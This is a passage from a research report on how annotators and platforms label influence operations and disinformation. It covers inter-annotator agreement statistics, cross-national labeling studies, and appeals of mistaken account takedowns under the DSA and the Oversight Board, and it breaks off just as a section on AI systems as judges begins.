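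Each annotator flagged 7% of the accounts. If they had done so at random, both would have flagged an account 0.07 × 0.07 of the time and both would have cleared it 0.93 × 0.93 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is about 0.87. They agreed on 90% of the accounts, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each had flagged half the accounts and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

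*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which gives 0.24 in this example. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. *Fleiss' kappa* also handles more than two annotators.

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on rare categories. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes this "kappa paradox" and an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one category dominates. AC1 is 0.89 for the table above because it gives much more credit for the 88 accounts that both annotators cleared. Kappa seems the better guide here, since the purpose is to find operations and these two annotators mostly flagged different accounts. It is hard to compare values between studies that use different statistics or whose categories differ in rarity.

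Kappa is also unstable in small samples. In *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), which presents a program for finding state-sponsored trolls on Reddit, two of the researchers checked the same 20 accounts that the program had cleared. One marked two accounts as trolls, and the other marked only one of those two. They agreed on 95% of the accounts, and their kappa was 0.64. If the second researcher had instead marked an account that the first had not, kappa would have been −0.07.

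Agreement between labelers also doesn't show that a label is right, because they may share a mistaken idea of what a bot looks like. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer's training data included many accounts that human labelers had rated as bots although they were clearly not automated.

### Propaganda about the Gaza war

Researchers do not seem to have published a study in which annotators from several countries decide whether the same accounts belong to an influence operation. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of seven operations, three experts labeled 102 posts, many of them borderline, for hostile content. They did not judge whether the accounts belonged to an operation.

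The nearest comparison is an exercise in labeling propaganda, described in *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024). It used 15,000 popular Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, divided equally among Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi. Six teams with 51 annotators labeled some or all of the posts as propaganda, not propaganda, unclear or not applicable. They had machine translations of posts in languages they could not read.

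| Team | Annotators | Kappa within the team | Kappa with other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 21 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Sina | 10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| The CyberEquity Lab | 5 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Bias Bluff Busters | 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sahara Pioneers | 4 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Narrative Navigators | 7 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Average | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Annotators in different teams chose the same label about half the time, compared with two-thirds within a team. A post reporting that Hamas had invited Elon Musk to see the devastation in Gaza split the teams evenly.

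Each team wrote its own guidelines, so two teams could disagree because they had defined propaganda differently. This gap therefore doesn't measure national disagreement. Sina's members agreed with each other much more than members of most teams did, but least of any team with outsiders. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024) describes the annotators as trained lawyers and thanks master's students in law and IT at Birzeit University, in the West Bank. The team's labels may reflect a Palestinian view of the war, a lawyer's view of propaganda or a different set of instructions.

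The annotators as a group may have favored one side. Posts that more teams called biased against Palestine also tended to get more propaganda labels, with a correlation of 0.74. For posts called biased against Israel, the correlation was −0.07. One explanation is that half of the annotators were native Arabic speakers and more of them sympathized with the Palestinians. Another is that the posts really differed, since many may have come from Israeli officials in wartime. Hebrew posts received 1.8 propaganda labels for every "not propaganda" label, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 in the other languages. Zaghouani and colleagues note that annotators could see a post's original language, which may have influenced them, and suggest comparing the results with a version that shows only translations.

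### Hate speech and offensive language

Studies of hate speech concern a different label, but they better separate the effect of labelers' nationality from the effect of their instructions. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts labeled by 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country judged every post using the same definition, and their majority vote set that country's label.

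All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Most of the disagreement in these figures would have occurred regardless of nationality. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five labels for each post at random from all 25, ignoring nationality, and the groups' majorities agreed about 81% of the time. The average pair of countries agreed only about two points less often. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often, a gap far larger than random variation would explain, so nationality matters for some pairs. However, Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans, Americans and the other three groups through different platforms, which may account for some of the apparent national difference.

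In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with more countries. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from every region rated each comment. Reliability was between 0.09 and 0.14 among people from the same region and about 0.10 or 0.11 between them and people from other regions. Within-region and cross-region reliability were equal for the Chinese-influenced region, while people in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other 36% more than with outsiders. All these values are low partly because the researchers chose half of the comments from those likely to cause disagreement.

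The same study measured people's moral values with a questionnaire, and these values sometimes predicted agreement better than where people lived. In one of six groups with similar answers, agreement among members was 46% higher than their agreement with outsiders, but in three of the other groups it was no higher.

More recent studies are broader but less useful for comparing countries, because they mostly use different posts for each country or language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had annotators sort posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 across languages and from 0.50 to 0.64 across English-speaking countries. *GENDIS* (2026) covers 3,200 YouTube comments each for India, Kenya and Nigeria. In all three, annotators agreed more on whether a comment was about gender than on whether it was negative. *POLAR*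 (2025), on polarizing posts in many languages, found that annotators interpreted the same guidelines differently depending on their culture and politics.

These results show how consistent annotators are within each country, but not whether Kenyans and Indians would agree about the same comment. The older design's strength was that it could show this.

### What the public counts as disinformation

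Surveys suggest that people in different countries define misinformation in much the same way. In *People's understanding of the concept of misinformation*, Adams, Meder and colleagues surveyed 4,407 people in Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. The most popular description, which 62% accepted, was information "intentionally designed to mislead." The pattern of answers did not appear to differ by country.

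The public's idea of misinformation is broad. In a six-country pilot survey of 1,897 people, *Public Evaluations of Misinformation and Motives for Sharing It* (Osman, 2024), 71% counted opinions presented as fact as misinformation, which would include much ordinary political commentary. Osman did not compare the countries because the samples were not representative.

People disagree more when they have to say who is responsible. For *Mistakenly misinformed or intentionally deceived?*, Hameleers, Tulin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 19,037 people in 19 countries in the spring of 2022 about who was spreading false information about the war in Ukraine. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave Russian sources an average of 5.29 and Ukrainian sources 3.87, and the answers depended on their country's position on the war. Serbia was the only country where people attributed the falsehoods more to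 a lack of access or expertise than to deliberate deception.

Russian sources may well have spread more falsehoods than Ukrainian ones, so blaming Russia more is not in itself a bias. Hameleers and colleagues did not measure how much false information either side produced. Most of the countries were European NATO members that supported Ukraine, so the survey is weak evidence about opinion in Asia or Africa.

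A shared definition does not remove this kind of disagreement. For *Misinformation according to news audiences*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 1,396 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same definition of misinformation and asked for an example about climate change. Participants mainly named sources from the other political side. An American liberal submitted a Fox News article, while Dutch conservatives pointed to established institutions such as the United Nations. The researchers did not fact-check the examples, so some may have been accurate.

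Judgments about foreign interference also depend on who benefits. In survey experiments reported in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks found that Americans were more likely to condemn foreign involvement that helped the opposing party than involvement that helped their own.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that majorities in 24 of 25 countries considered false information online a major threat, with Israel the exception at 43%. People who share this concern may disagree about what counts as false information, so two governments could cite such figures in support of the same policy and then each apply it to the other's broadcasters.

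### Why annotators disagree, and what training can fix

Missing local knowledge is the easiest cause to deal with. For *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), a Portuguese and a Brazilian annotator labeled Brazilian news. Despite the shared language, the Portuguese annotator sometimes had to look up abbreviations such as STF, Brazil's Supreme Court, and found some of the political context hard to follow. One post in CREHate mentioned the repeal of "377A" without explaining that this was a Singaporean law against sex between men. Background notes can supply these facts, but hiring local annotators is probably better for slang and irony. Sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement in a sample of 400 disputed CREHate posts.

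Ambiguous instructions can also be fixed, but sometimes more practice isn't enough and the categories have to change. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), Kenyan annotators disagreed about posts that targeted the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two ethnic groups then in power. The available labels included ethnic minorities and indigenous groups, but neither fitted. After several discussions, the annotators and researchers added "large ethnic groups." Annotators faced a similar difficulty in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), where they had to choose the most important of 14 labels for a tweet that might fit several.

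Discussion can greatly increase agreement between labelers. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), professional annotators marked passages that used particular propaganda techniques. Their agreement, measured with a related statistic for marked passages, was between 0.31 and 0.34 in a trial and rose to about 0.75 after they discussed disputed cases with a third person. Because the labels were no longer independent after the discussion, the higher figure shows that the annotators could reach a consensus but doesn't show that they would agree on a new article.

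Disagreement over values is harder to resolve. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyzed the hate speech dataset HateXplain and found that 42.6% of all disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Both sides thought the post was bad but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. A platform that has a rule to enforce can reasonably train annotators to apply one threshold, but this removes the disagreement from the data without settling whether the threshold is right.

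Training is least likely to remove disagreements caused by national or partisan interest. The Americans and the Dutch disagreed even though they had all read the same definition. *When a Language Question Is at Stake* (2023), which labeled Ukrainian wartime posts, recorded which of its 15 volunteers were still in Ukraine and gave the final check to three linguists living abroad. This may reduce the effects of immediate danger, but the researchers thought that Ukrainians abroad perceived the war much as those at home did.

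The instructions given to annotators can also favor one side. The guidelines for *HQP* (2023), a dataset of tweets, define propaganda broadly but focus on Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. One tweet argued that the conflict was Russia's war and not just Putin's, and the researchers list its propaganda label as a mistake. Training annotators to follow these guidelines more closely would make them more consistent in leaving pro-Ukrainian propaganda unmarked. The narrow focus is defensible for a study of Russian campaigns, but a classifier trained on these labels does not detect propaganda in general.

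### How to combine conflicting labels

Most researchers reduce several annotators' answers to one label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in additional annotators, eight that held meetings and nine that discarded disputed items. Only 18 reported location-based information such as the annotators' nationality, so users of the other datasets usually can't tell which countries the majority came from.

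A majority vote is easy to compute and cancels out careless mistakes. Its main weakness is that when people disagree for good reasons, the result depends on whom the researchers recruited. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another would call a post propaganda. A panel of five from the first country will label it propaganda 84% of the time, and a panel from the second only 16% of the time. The vote makes both countries look more united than they are.

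Expert adjudication works well when labelers disagree because they lack knowledge or the instructions are unclear, since a specialist can look things up and explain the rule. However, experts also have nationalities and opinions, and the final label may reflect only what the expert thinks. For HQP, for example, the researchers sent each disputed tweet to one of the "top 25" annotators, whom they had selected partly for agreeing with other annotators and with the researchers' own labels. People with an unusual but correct reading were therefore less likely to be chosen to settle disputes. Training also doesn't necessarily make other labelers agree with experts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites earlier work in which amateurs labeled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had been trained.

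Researchers can keep the full distribution of labels rather than a single label, recording, for example, that three of five annotators chose "propaganda." But a platform has to remove a network or leave it up, so somebody must still decide whether 60% is enough to remove it. The percentage is also imprecise. If three of five randomly chosen people say "propaganda," the share of the whole population who would say so could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

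The most ambitious proposal is to train a separate model for each community, so that a joke among Singaporeans is judged by Singaporean standards. But communities disagree internally. In D3CODE, people in the same region agreed with each other hardly more than with outsiders, and IYKYK describes similarly mixed attitudes within communities toward slurs that some members have reclaimed. A community's model may therefore represent its majority, which repeats on a smaller scale the problem with voting. Davani and colleagues warn against using their regional results to set different moderation policies.

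Modeling each annotator separately avoids assuming that a whole community shares one view, but it did not narrow the accuracy gap between disputed and agreed posts in HateXplain. With ordinary training, accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on disputed posts, and with separate outputs for each annotator it was 28 points lower. These results come from one dataset, and more labels per annotator might help.

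Using separate models for different communities has another drawback for influence operations. A Russian model and a Texan model could give different answers about whether staff in St. Petersburg ran "Heart of Texas", even though that question has only one correct answer. Governments would also have an interest in controlling their own country's model.

### From posts to networks

The FIGNEWS annotators saw the text of a post and its translation, but not who had published it, when, or how many people had responded, and they had none of a platform's private records. Their low agreement on propaganda posts therefore should not be read as an error rate for takedowns. TROLLMAGNIFIER acknowledges that inflammatory or off-topic posts do not prove that an account is a troll, but its researchers could judge only posts in their manual check.

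Annotators agree much more when the evidence is in front of them. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots in GitHub* (2020), pairs of raters read the comments of about 5,000 accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many bots there post the same message repeatedly and don't try to hide. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 before discussion and 0.96 afterwards, when only four accounts remained in dispute. Investigators from different countries might agree just as easily about who controls a network if they have good records.

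Investigators with identical evidence might still disagree about whether a network breaks a rule because, as Douek pointed out, someone has to decide how much inauthenticity is enough. This is similar to deciding where the boundary lies between hateful and offensive posts.

One wrong decision about a network can also mislabel every account in it, whereas independent errors on thousands of posts partly cancel out.

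Researchers could test this by giving investigators in several countries the same case files, with login and payment records but without the names of the countries involved. Some of the files could describe cases like the South Korean one, where a court has already identified the operators. If the investigators' conclusions still differed by country, differences in evidence could not be the reason.

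## Notice, appeal and correction of mistaken labels

People who lose an account in a takedown can appeal to the company, sue it or, in some countries, complain to an outside body. In the best-documented cases, they got their accounts back mainly because somebody with contacts at the company spoke up for them.

### Tunisia, 2020

On the night of May 29, 2020, the Tunisian blogger Sarah Ben Hamadi found that Facebook had deactivated her account. She thought somebody had hacked her. Facebook told her that the "decision is final" and that the company could not explain it "for security reasons." Meshkal's *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists* reports that the same thing happened that weekend to journalists, musicians and the managers of a restaurant. Local organizations listed more than 60 such accounts, according to Access Now's *Transparency required*.

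A week later Facebook announced that it had removed 182 Facebook accounts, 446 Pages and 209 Instagram accounts, which it linked to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations firm. The firm had used fake accounts to pose as locals in other African countries. The Digital Forensic Research Lab published its own investigation of the firm on the same day. Neither report listed the people who had lost accounts, so Ben Hamadi could not have learned from either report whether Facebook had taken her for a UReputation operative.

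Facebook's ordinary appeal process did little good. Steve Abdelatif, who runs a restaurant in Tunis, appealed through the online form. Facebook replied by email that something he had posted broke the rules and that it would not reactivate his account. He then spoke to IWatch, a Tunisian transparency group that Facebook had made a "Trusted Partner," and had his account back half an hour later, though he wasn't sure that IWatch was the reason. A French journalist, Benoit Delmas, recovered his account within minutes of asking Facebook's Paris office for comment. Access Now reports that other users sent in identity documents and still lost their appeals. An identity document shows that a user is a real person, but not whether she works for an influence operation.

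Facebook restored 28 accounts and blamed a "technical error." These included 22 of the 56 accounts that IWatch had asked it to restore. After the takedown report, IWatch rechecked its list and found that 13 of the 56 accounts belonged to people who had worked for UReputation, none of which had been restored. The remaining 21 accounts were also still missing, and IWatch had not identified their owners as UReputation employees.

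The DJ Hamdi Toukebri was among those still locked out, and he had also lost a Page with 14,000 followers. He told Meshkal that he had friends of friends at the firm but no connection of his own, and that IWatch had stopped answering him. IWatch was not neutral, since UReputation had reportedly worked for a presidential candidate who had used his media network to attack IWatch's leaders.

Facebook admitted to mistakes but never confirmed that they came from the UReputation takedown. The best evidence that they did comes from Andy Carvin, lead author of the Digital Forensic Research Lab's report, who had seen Facebook's data. He told Meshkal that Facebook had removed innocent accounts at the same moment as UReputation's, although they were not in the data, and that he was "almost certain it was an accident." Haythem El Mekki, a radio host who lost his account, believed that Facebook had counted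 employees' friends, fellow Page administrators and fellow group members as part of the firm, but he would not name his source.

The claim of error remains an allegation for users who are still locked out of their accounts. Some Tunisian artists and musicians were still waiting to regain access when a coalition of rights groups published WITNESS's *Open Letter to Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube*. Access Now also names an activist, an artist and a journalist who lost their accounts in a 2019 takedown in Egypt, but it cites no admission of error by Facebook in their cases.

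### Can people appeal a takedown like any other removal?

Facebook offered less recourse than usual in Tunisia. El Mekki said that after earlier suspensions it had asked him to verify his identity or let him request an investigation, and that it had never before called a decision final. In a letter reproduced in Access Now's *Rights groups to Facebook on Tunisia's “disappeared” accounts*, fourteen organizations reminded Facebook that it had promised in 2018 to notify every user and to allow appeals in most cases.

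Meta's current rule on inauthentic behavior sets out what the company removes but contains nothing about notice or appeal. TikTok, X and YouTube have general forms for contesting a suspension. Their public reports on influence operations don't make clear how many of the people they removed have used these forms, or how often they succeeded. Outside the European Union, then, an account holder depends largely on what the company chooses to offer.

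In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives account holders the same rights at all four companies. The act has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. It covers any suspension or termination of an account for breaking a platform's terms, with no exception for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB).

| Stage | What the law gives the account holder | Difficulty in a takedown |
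|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The rule, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, and how to contest it | The platform need only be as specific as is "reasonably possible" |
| Internal complaint | A free review, available for six months, that software alone may not decide | The company that made the accusation also judges the appeal |
| Out-of-court body | A decision by certified outsiders, free or for a small fee | The decision does not bind the platform |
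| Court | A binding judgment | Cost and delay |

The Tunisian notices would almost certainly have broken this law. A notice that named the CIB rule but not the network would be a closer case. The statement must give people enough information to use their right of appeal, and they can hardly contest belonging to a network they can't identify. A platform could reply that naming the network is not reasonably possible because it would expose the platform's methods.

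The law also excuses platforms from giving reasons when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content," which covers spam sent by fake accounts. A political operation is not obviously commercial, so its members should get reasons. But many networks mix politics with moneymaking, and the platform makes the first decision about whether a network counts as commercial.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people challenge decisions effectively, partly because users could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). This is a serious defect for someone accused of coordinated inauthentic behavior, whose best defense may be a fact the company doesn't know, such as that several people use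 the same office computer.

Users can next take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. X users have to find another certified body. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre accepted disputes about accounts suspended within the previous six months. It received more than 24,000 complaints that year, according to Courthouse News. It decided many of them by default because the platforms had not sent it the disputed content. Platforms that don't hand over a disputed post seem unlikely to hand over the login records that tie an account to a network.

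### What reversal rates show

The EU publishes far more about platforms' decisions than any other government, but little of it concerns influence operations. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, of which 43%, or about 1.6 billion, were for fully automated decisions. Unsafe products and missing consumer information were among the most common violations, so the 43% figure partly reflects decisions about online shopping and is a poor guide to takedowns of influence operations.

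Users who contest platforms' decisions win fairly often. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39%. Out-of-court bodies have reviewed far fewer cases, just over 1,800 according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

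None of these totals shows accounts removed for influence operations separately. The EU's reporting template has a keyword for "inauthentic accounts," but places it under scams and fraud, as Mercedes-Benz's *Transparency reports MBI 2026* (2026) shows. A count based on that keyword would combine romance scammers with troll farms and miss any operation that a platform filed under another heading.

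The 30% figure is a reversal rate, which covers only the removals that somebody appealed. It can be much higher than the error rate, the share of all removals that are wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million accounts and 5% of the removals are mistakes. One in ten of the wrongly removed people appeals, and one in a hundred of the correctly removed people does. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse about 34% of them.

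| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |
| Accounts that careful reviewers restore | 4,000 | 475 | 4,475 |
| Accounts that careless reviewers restore | 500 | 475 | 975 |

The reversal rate is 31% with careful reviewers, about six times the true error rate, but it falls to 7% with careless reviewers who reject nine in ten justified appeals. Worse reviewing would therefore make the platform look more accurate. Dividing reversals by all removals understates the error rate, giving less than half a percent even with careful reviewers.

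Default decisions distort the reversal rate further, because a platform can lose a case by failing to send a file. Even the direction of the bias is hard to guess in a takedown. The operators might abandon their fake accounts, which would raise the rate, or appeal for all of them, which would lower it. Some innocent people never appeal because they read in the notice that the decision is final.

A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate. If reviewers re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen removals, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found 50 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. Platforms have some internal figures of this kind. According to an earlier Oversight Board decision, reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Facebook acknowledged that it tracked error rates separately for human moderators and automation, but refused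 to give them to the Board, saying the Board did not reasonably need them.

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, reviews the company's content decisions. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but a person who loses an account in a takedown can't bring a case. The Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) require an appellant to have an active Facebook or Instagram account and to appeal a decision about a single item, such as a post, photo or comment. Someone who has lost every account therefore can't appeal, and having a spare account doesn't help, because a removed account isn't a single item of content. Meta's *Further asked questions* says that groups, Pages and events will come within the Board's scope "in the future."

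Meta itself can refer cases to the Oversight Board, which is how the Board got its first case about a permanently disabled account. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 4, 2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban, but it had no statement from the account holder because he had not brought the case.

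The Board was more critical of how Meta disables accounts in general. It received more than 750 usable public comments, many from people who said they did not know why they had lost their accounts or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These comments are anecdotal, as the Board noted, and innocent people had more reason to write in. The decision sets out principles for the whole industry:

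- **Notice.** Companies should promptly tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal, and should keep this information available after the account is gone. They should also disclose any government request behind the decision.
- **Automation.** Users should learn what part it played, both in reviewing their behavior and in imposing the penalty.
- **Human review.** Companies should give priority to human review in borderline cases. An appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process again.
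- **Written reasons.** Users should be able to explain in writing why they think the decision was wrong.

Meta does not have to respond to these as it would to formal recommendations. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it expects to issue some in later account cases. McConnell, who sits on the Board, confirmed in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that it does not yet have a mandate to accept account cases.

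For takedowns, the principle on written reasons may matter more than the one on human review. Human investigators usually make the original decision about a network, so a second reviewer looking at the same records may well repeat their mistake. The account holder is the most likely source of new information.

The Oversight Board does not appear to have ever ruled on a removal for coordinated inauthentic behavior. Its closest case is *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, from March 2026. A Facebook Page that claimed to be a news source had posted a fake video of destruction in Haifa, Israel, which drew more than 700,000 views. After the Board asked who was behind the Page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for engagement abuse and inauthenticity. The Board's ruling concerned the label on the video, so it did not decide whether Meta was right to disable the accounts.

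### In court

American courts rarely examine whether a platform's label is correct. The Federal Agency of News, a Russian outlet, sued Facebook after losing its Page in a 2018 takedown aimed at the Internet Research Agency. The outlet said it was an independent news business. A federal court in California dismissed the suit in 2019 and an amended version in 2020, mainly because Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what others post, also protected Facebook's decision to remove the Page. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the outlet belonged to an influence operation.

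In July 2021, in cases about hate speech, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook's terms had to provide for telling users before suspending their accounts, giving the reason and letting them reply. Applied strictly to the takedown of an influence operation, this rule would warn the operators. The DSA requires only a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect.

### "No Unite the Right 2"

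In the July 2018 takedown, Facebook removed the "Resisters" Page and its event page for "No Unite the Right 2 - DC," a protest against a white supremacist rally in Washington. About 2,600 people had marked themselves interested and more than 600 attending, according to CBS News. Facebook contacted the administrators of the five legitimate Pages that had co-hosted the event and planned to inform those users too.

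The organizers objected at once. One of them told WPSU (2018) that activists had been planning the protests since June, at first offline. The organizers conceded to DCist (2018) that "Resisters" had created the event page, but said that local groups had filled it with their own messages, graphics and videos. Another organizer told Colorlines (*Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page*) that the removal had cut them off from people they had reached. The EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that the organizers had had no chance to dispute the claim of Russian connections.

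The label on "Resisters" was probably not mistaken. Nobody has shown that "Resisters" was genuine, and critics' strongest complaint is that Facebook also removed the event page for a real protest. Facebook explained its decision but apparently did not restore the page. It could have transferred the event to one of the five co-hosts, which would have removed the operators and kept the guest list. Meta's current rule, which lets uninvolved communities stay, would allow something like this but does not require it.

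### Twitter's corrections

Twitter made a plainer mistake with Robert Delaware, an American. It suspended his account in October 2017 and included him in a list it sent to Congress of accounts linked to the Russian troll farm. Members of Congress published the list, and a reporter found him on it. Twitter first said it was confident in its methods, then reactivated the account after the story appeared, according to VICE's *Twitter Re-Activated an Account*. It did not explain the error or say whether there were others. In January 2018, Twitter reported another 1,062 IRA-linked accounts and mentioned that it had restored "a few" to legitimate users (Twitter, 2018).

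Reddit faced similar complaints that spring. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) reported that the company had banned several people without provable links to the IRA. Reddit may have had evidence it didn't publish, so these bans were not necessarily wrong.

In February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts from its public data on the IRA because it now believed that a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Twitter found the error itself as it continued to investigate. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that the two groups were confused partly because both had used the same obscure internet phone provider to create accounts. That June, Twitter announced that another 33 accounts that had shown early signs of a Russian link seemed to belong to a commercial firm from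 Venezuela.

The 228 accounts were well under a tenth of the IRA data, but they had posted heavily, so a count of mislabeled accounts would greatly understate the damage from this error. The Senate Intelligence Committee had displayed a chart of an apparent surge in Russian activity in 2017, and Bloomberg had reported that recycled stories from one partisan American website made up as much as 95% of the IRA's English tweets that October. After the correction, most of this activity was attributed to someone else. Researchers at Clemson University, who had built their own copy of the data and had to revise it, said the surge never happened.

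Twitter corrected the attribution but did not restore the accounts, because it still considered them part of an operation. The correction therefore mainly helped researchers and did nothing for the people behind the accounts. Outsiders could not check the new attribution any better than the old one.

### The argument over secrecy

The companies' best argument for keeping evidence secret is that operators would learn from it. If Meta told each suspended user how it had linked the account to a network, an operation with 500 accounts could file 500 appeals and compare the answers to learn which phones, payments and habits had exposed it and which accounts had escaped notice. The evidence may also include other people's login records or a tip from the police.

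Twitter also argued in 2019 that its investigators used thousands of signals, most of them invisible to outsiders, and that people who judge accounts from public data often accuse genuine users who merely share a political view. If so, releasing part of the evidence could lead to more false accusations. Publishing names can also harm the people named. Delaware's account appeared on a list of supposed Russian trolls before anyone had asked him about it.

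Critics reply that people can't answer an accusation they can't examine. Toukebri did not know whether Facebook objected to a friend, a Page or a device, so he could only deny everything, which a guilty person would also do. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A reporter could find the Delaware case because the list was public, but in Tunisia nobody outside Facebook and its research partner could compare the innocent accounts with UReputation's.

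The same problem arises when researchers do the labeling. Hamilton 68, an American dashboard launched in 2017, tracked a secret list of accounts that its makers associated with Russian influence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, the organization behind the dashboard, acknowledges in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that the list included some genuine Americans, but says it never called them bots or Russians. It kept the list private partly to protect their anonymity. This spared them a public accusation, but it also prevented them from objecting to their inclusion and journalists who cited the dashboard from knowing whose posts it counted.

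Both arguments have force, but the need for secrecy doesn't justify a notice as empty as the one Ben Hamadi received. Operators learn almost nothing from being told which rule they broke or, once the company has announced a network's removal, that they supposedly belong to that network. Facebook revealed in 2018 how it had connected "Resisters" to the IRA. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a detection method still works and operators haven't noticed it.

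### Between secrecy and disclosure

One compromise is to give the account holder a general reason for the label. Meta could tell a person that her account was connected to a named network through a shared device or a jointly run Page, without giving details of the device or of how the link was detected. She could then reply that she had sold the phone or had helped a client with one post. Operators who filed many appeals would still learn something from the responses, so Meta might have to keep its answers very general.

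Another is confidential review by an independent expert who sees all the evidence and reports only a conclusion. Similarly, in British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence on behalf of the accused but generally can't discuss it with them. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case about detained terrorism suspects, that this is fair only if the accused know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Losing an account is far less serious than detention, but an expert reviewing a label may also need information from the account holder. The expert could confirm that two accounts had used the same phone, for example, without knowing that the second user had bought it secondhand.

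Facebook has already tried something close to expert review, though not as part of an appeal. It gave the Digital Forensic Research Lab data on the UReputation network, which let Carvin tell that some of the deactivated accounts were not in it. This is good evidence that an outsider with access to the data can catch mistakes. But Carvin needed Facebook's permission to share the data and had no power to restore accounts. Facebook had also given his employer, the Atlantic Council, more than $1 million in 2018, which would be a conflict of interest for a formal reviewer.

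The Oversight Board would be a more independent reviewer, and its bylaws already require it to keep users' data confidential. Meta would have to widen the Board's mandate and give up some control over the evidence, which it can now withhold from the Board on legal, privacy or safety grounds. The Board would also need investigators who can read login records. Reviewing whole networks might be more practical than hearing thousands of separate appeals, if the reviewer also checked a random sample of accounts at the edge of each network, where innocent contacts are most likely to be.

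A third possibility is to suspend accounts before deleting them. The EFF wanted users to be able to challenge removals in advance, but advance notice would give operators time to destroy evidence or move their audience elsewhere. If the company froze the whole network at once and kept its contents for a few weeks, the operation would stop, and anyone suspended by mistake could still recover their photographs, contacts and followers. This would not have saved the Washington protest's event page, because the protest was less than two weeks away.

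## AI systems as judges of influence operations

Human investigators made the findings that led to the takedowns described so far. Large language models now do a growing share of the related work, and at Meta they have replaced about half of ordinary human content review. A company that wants to use these models to judge whether a network is an influence operation has to decide what evidence to give them and who checks the results.

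### What the companies have delegated

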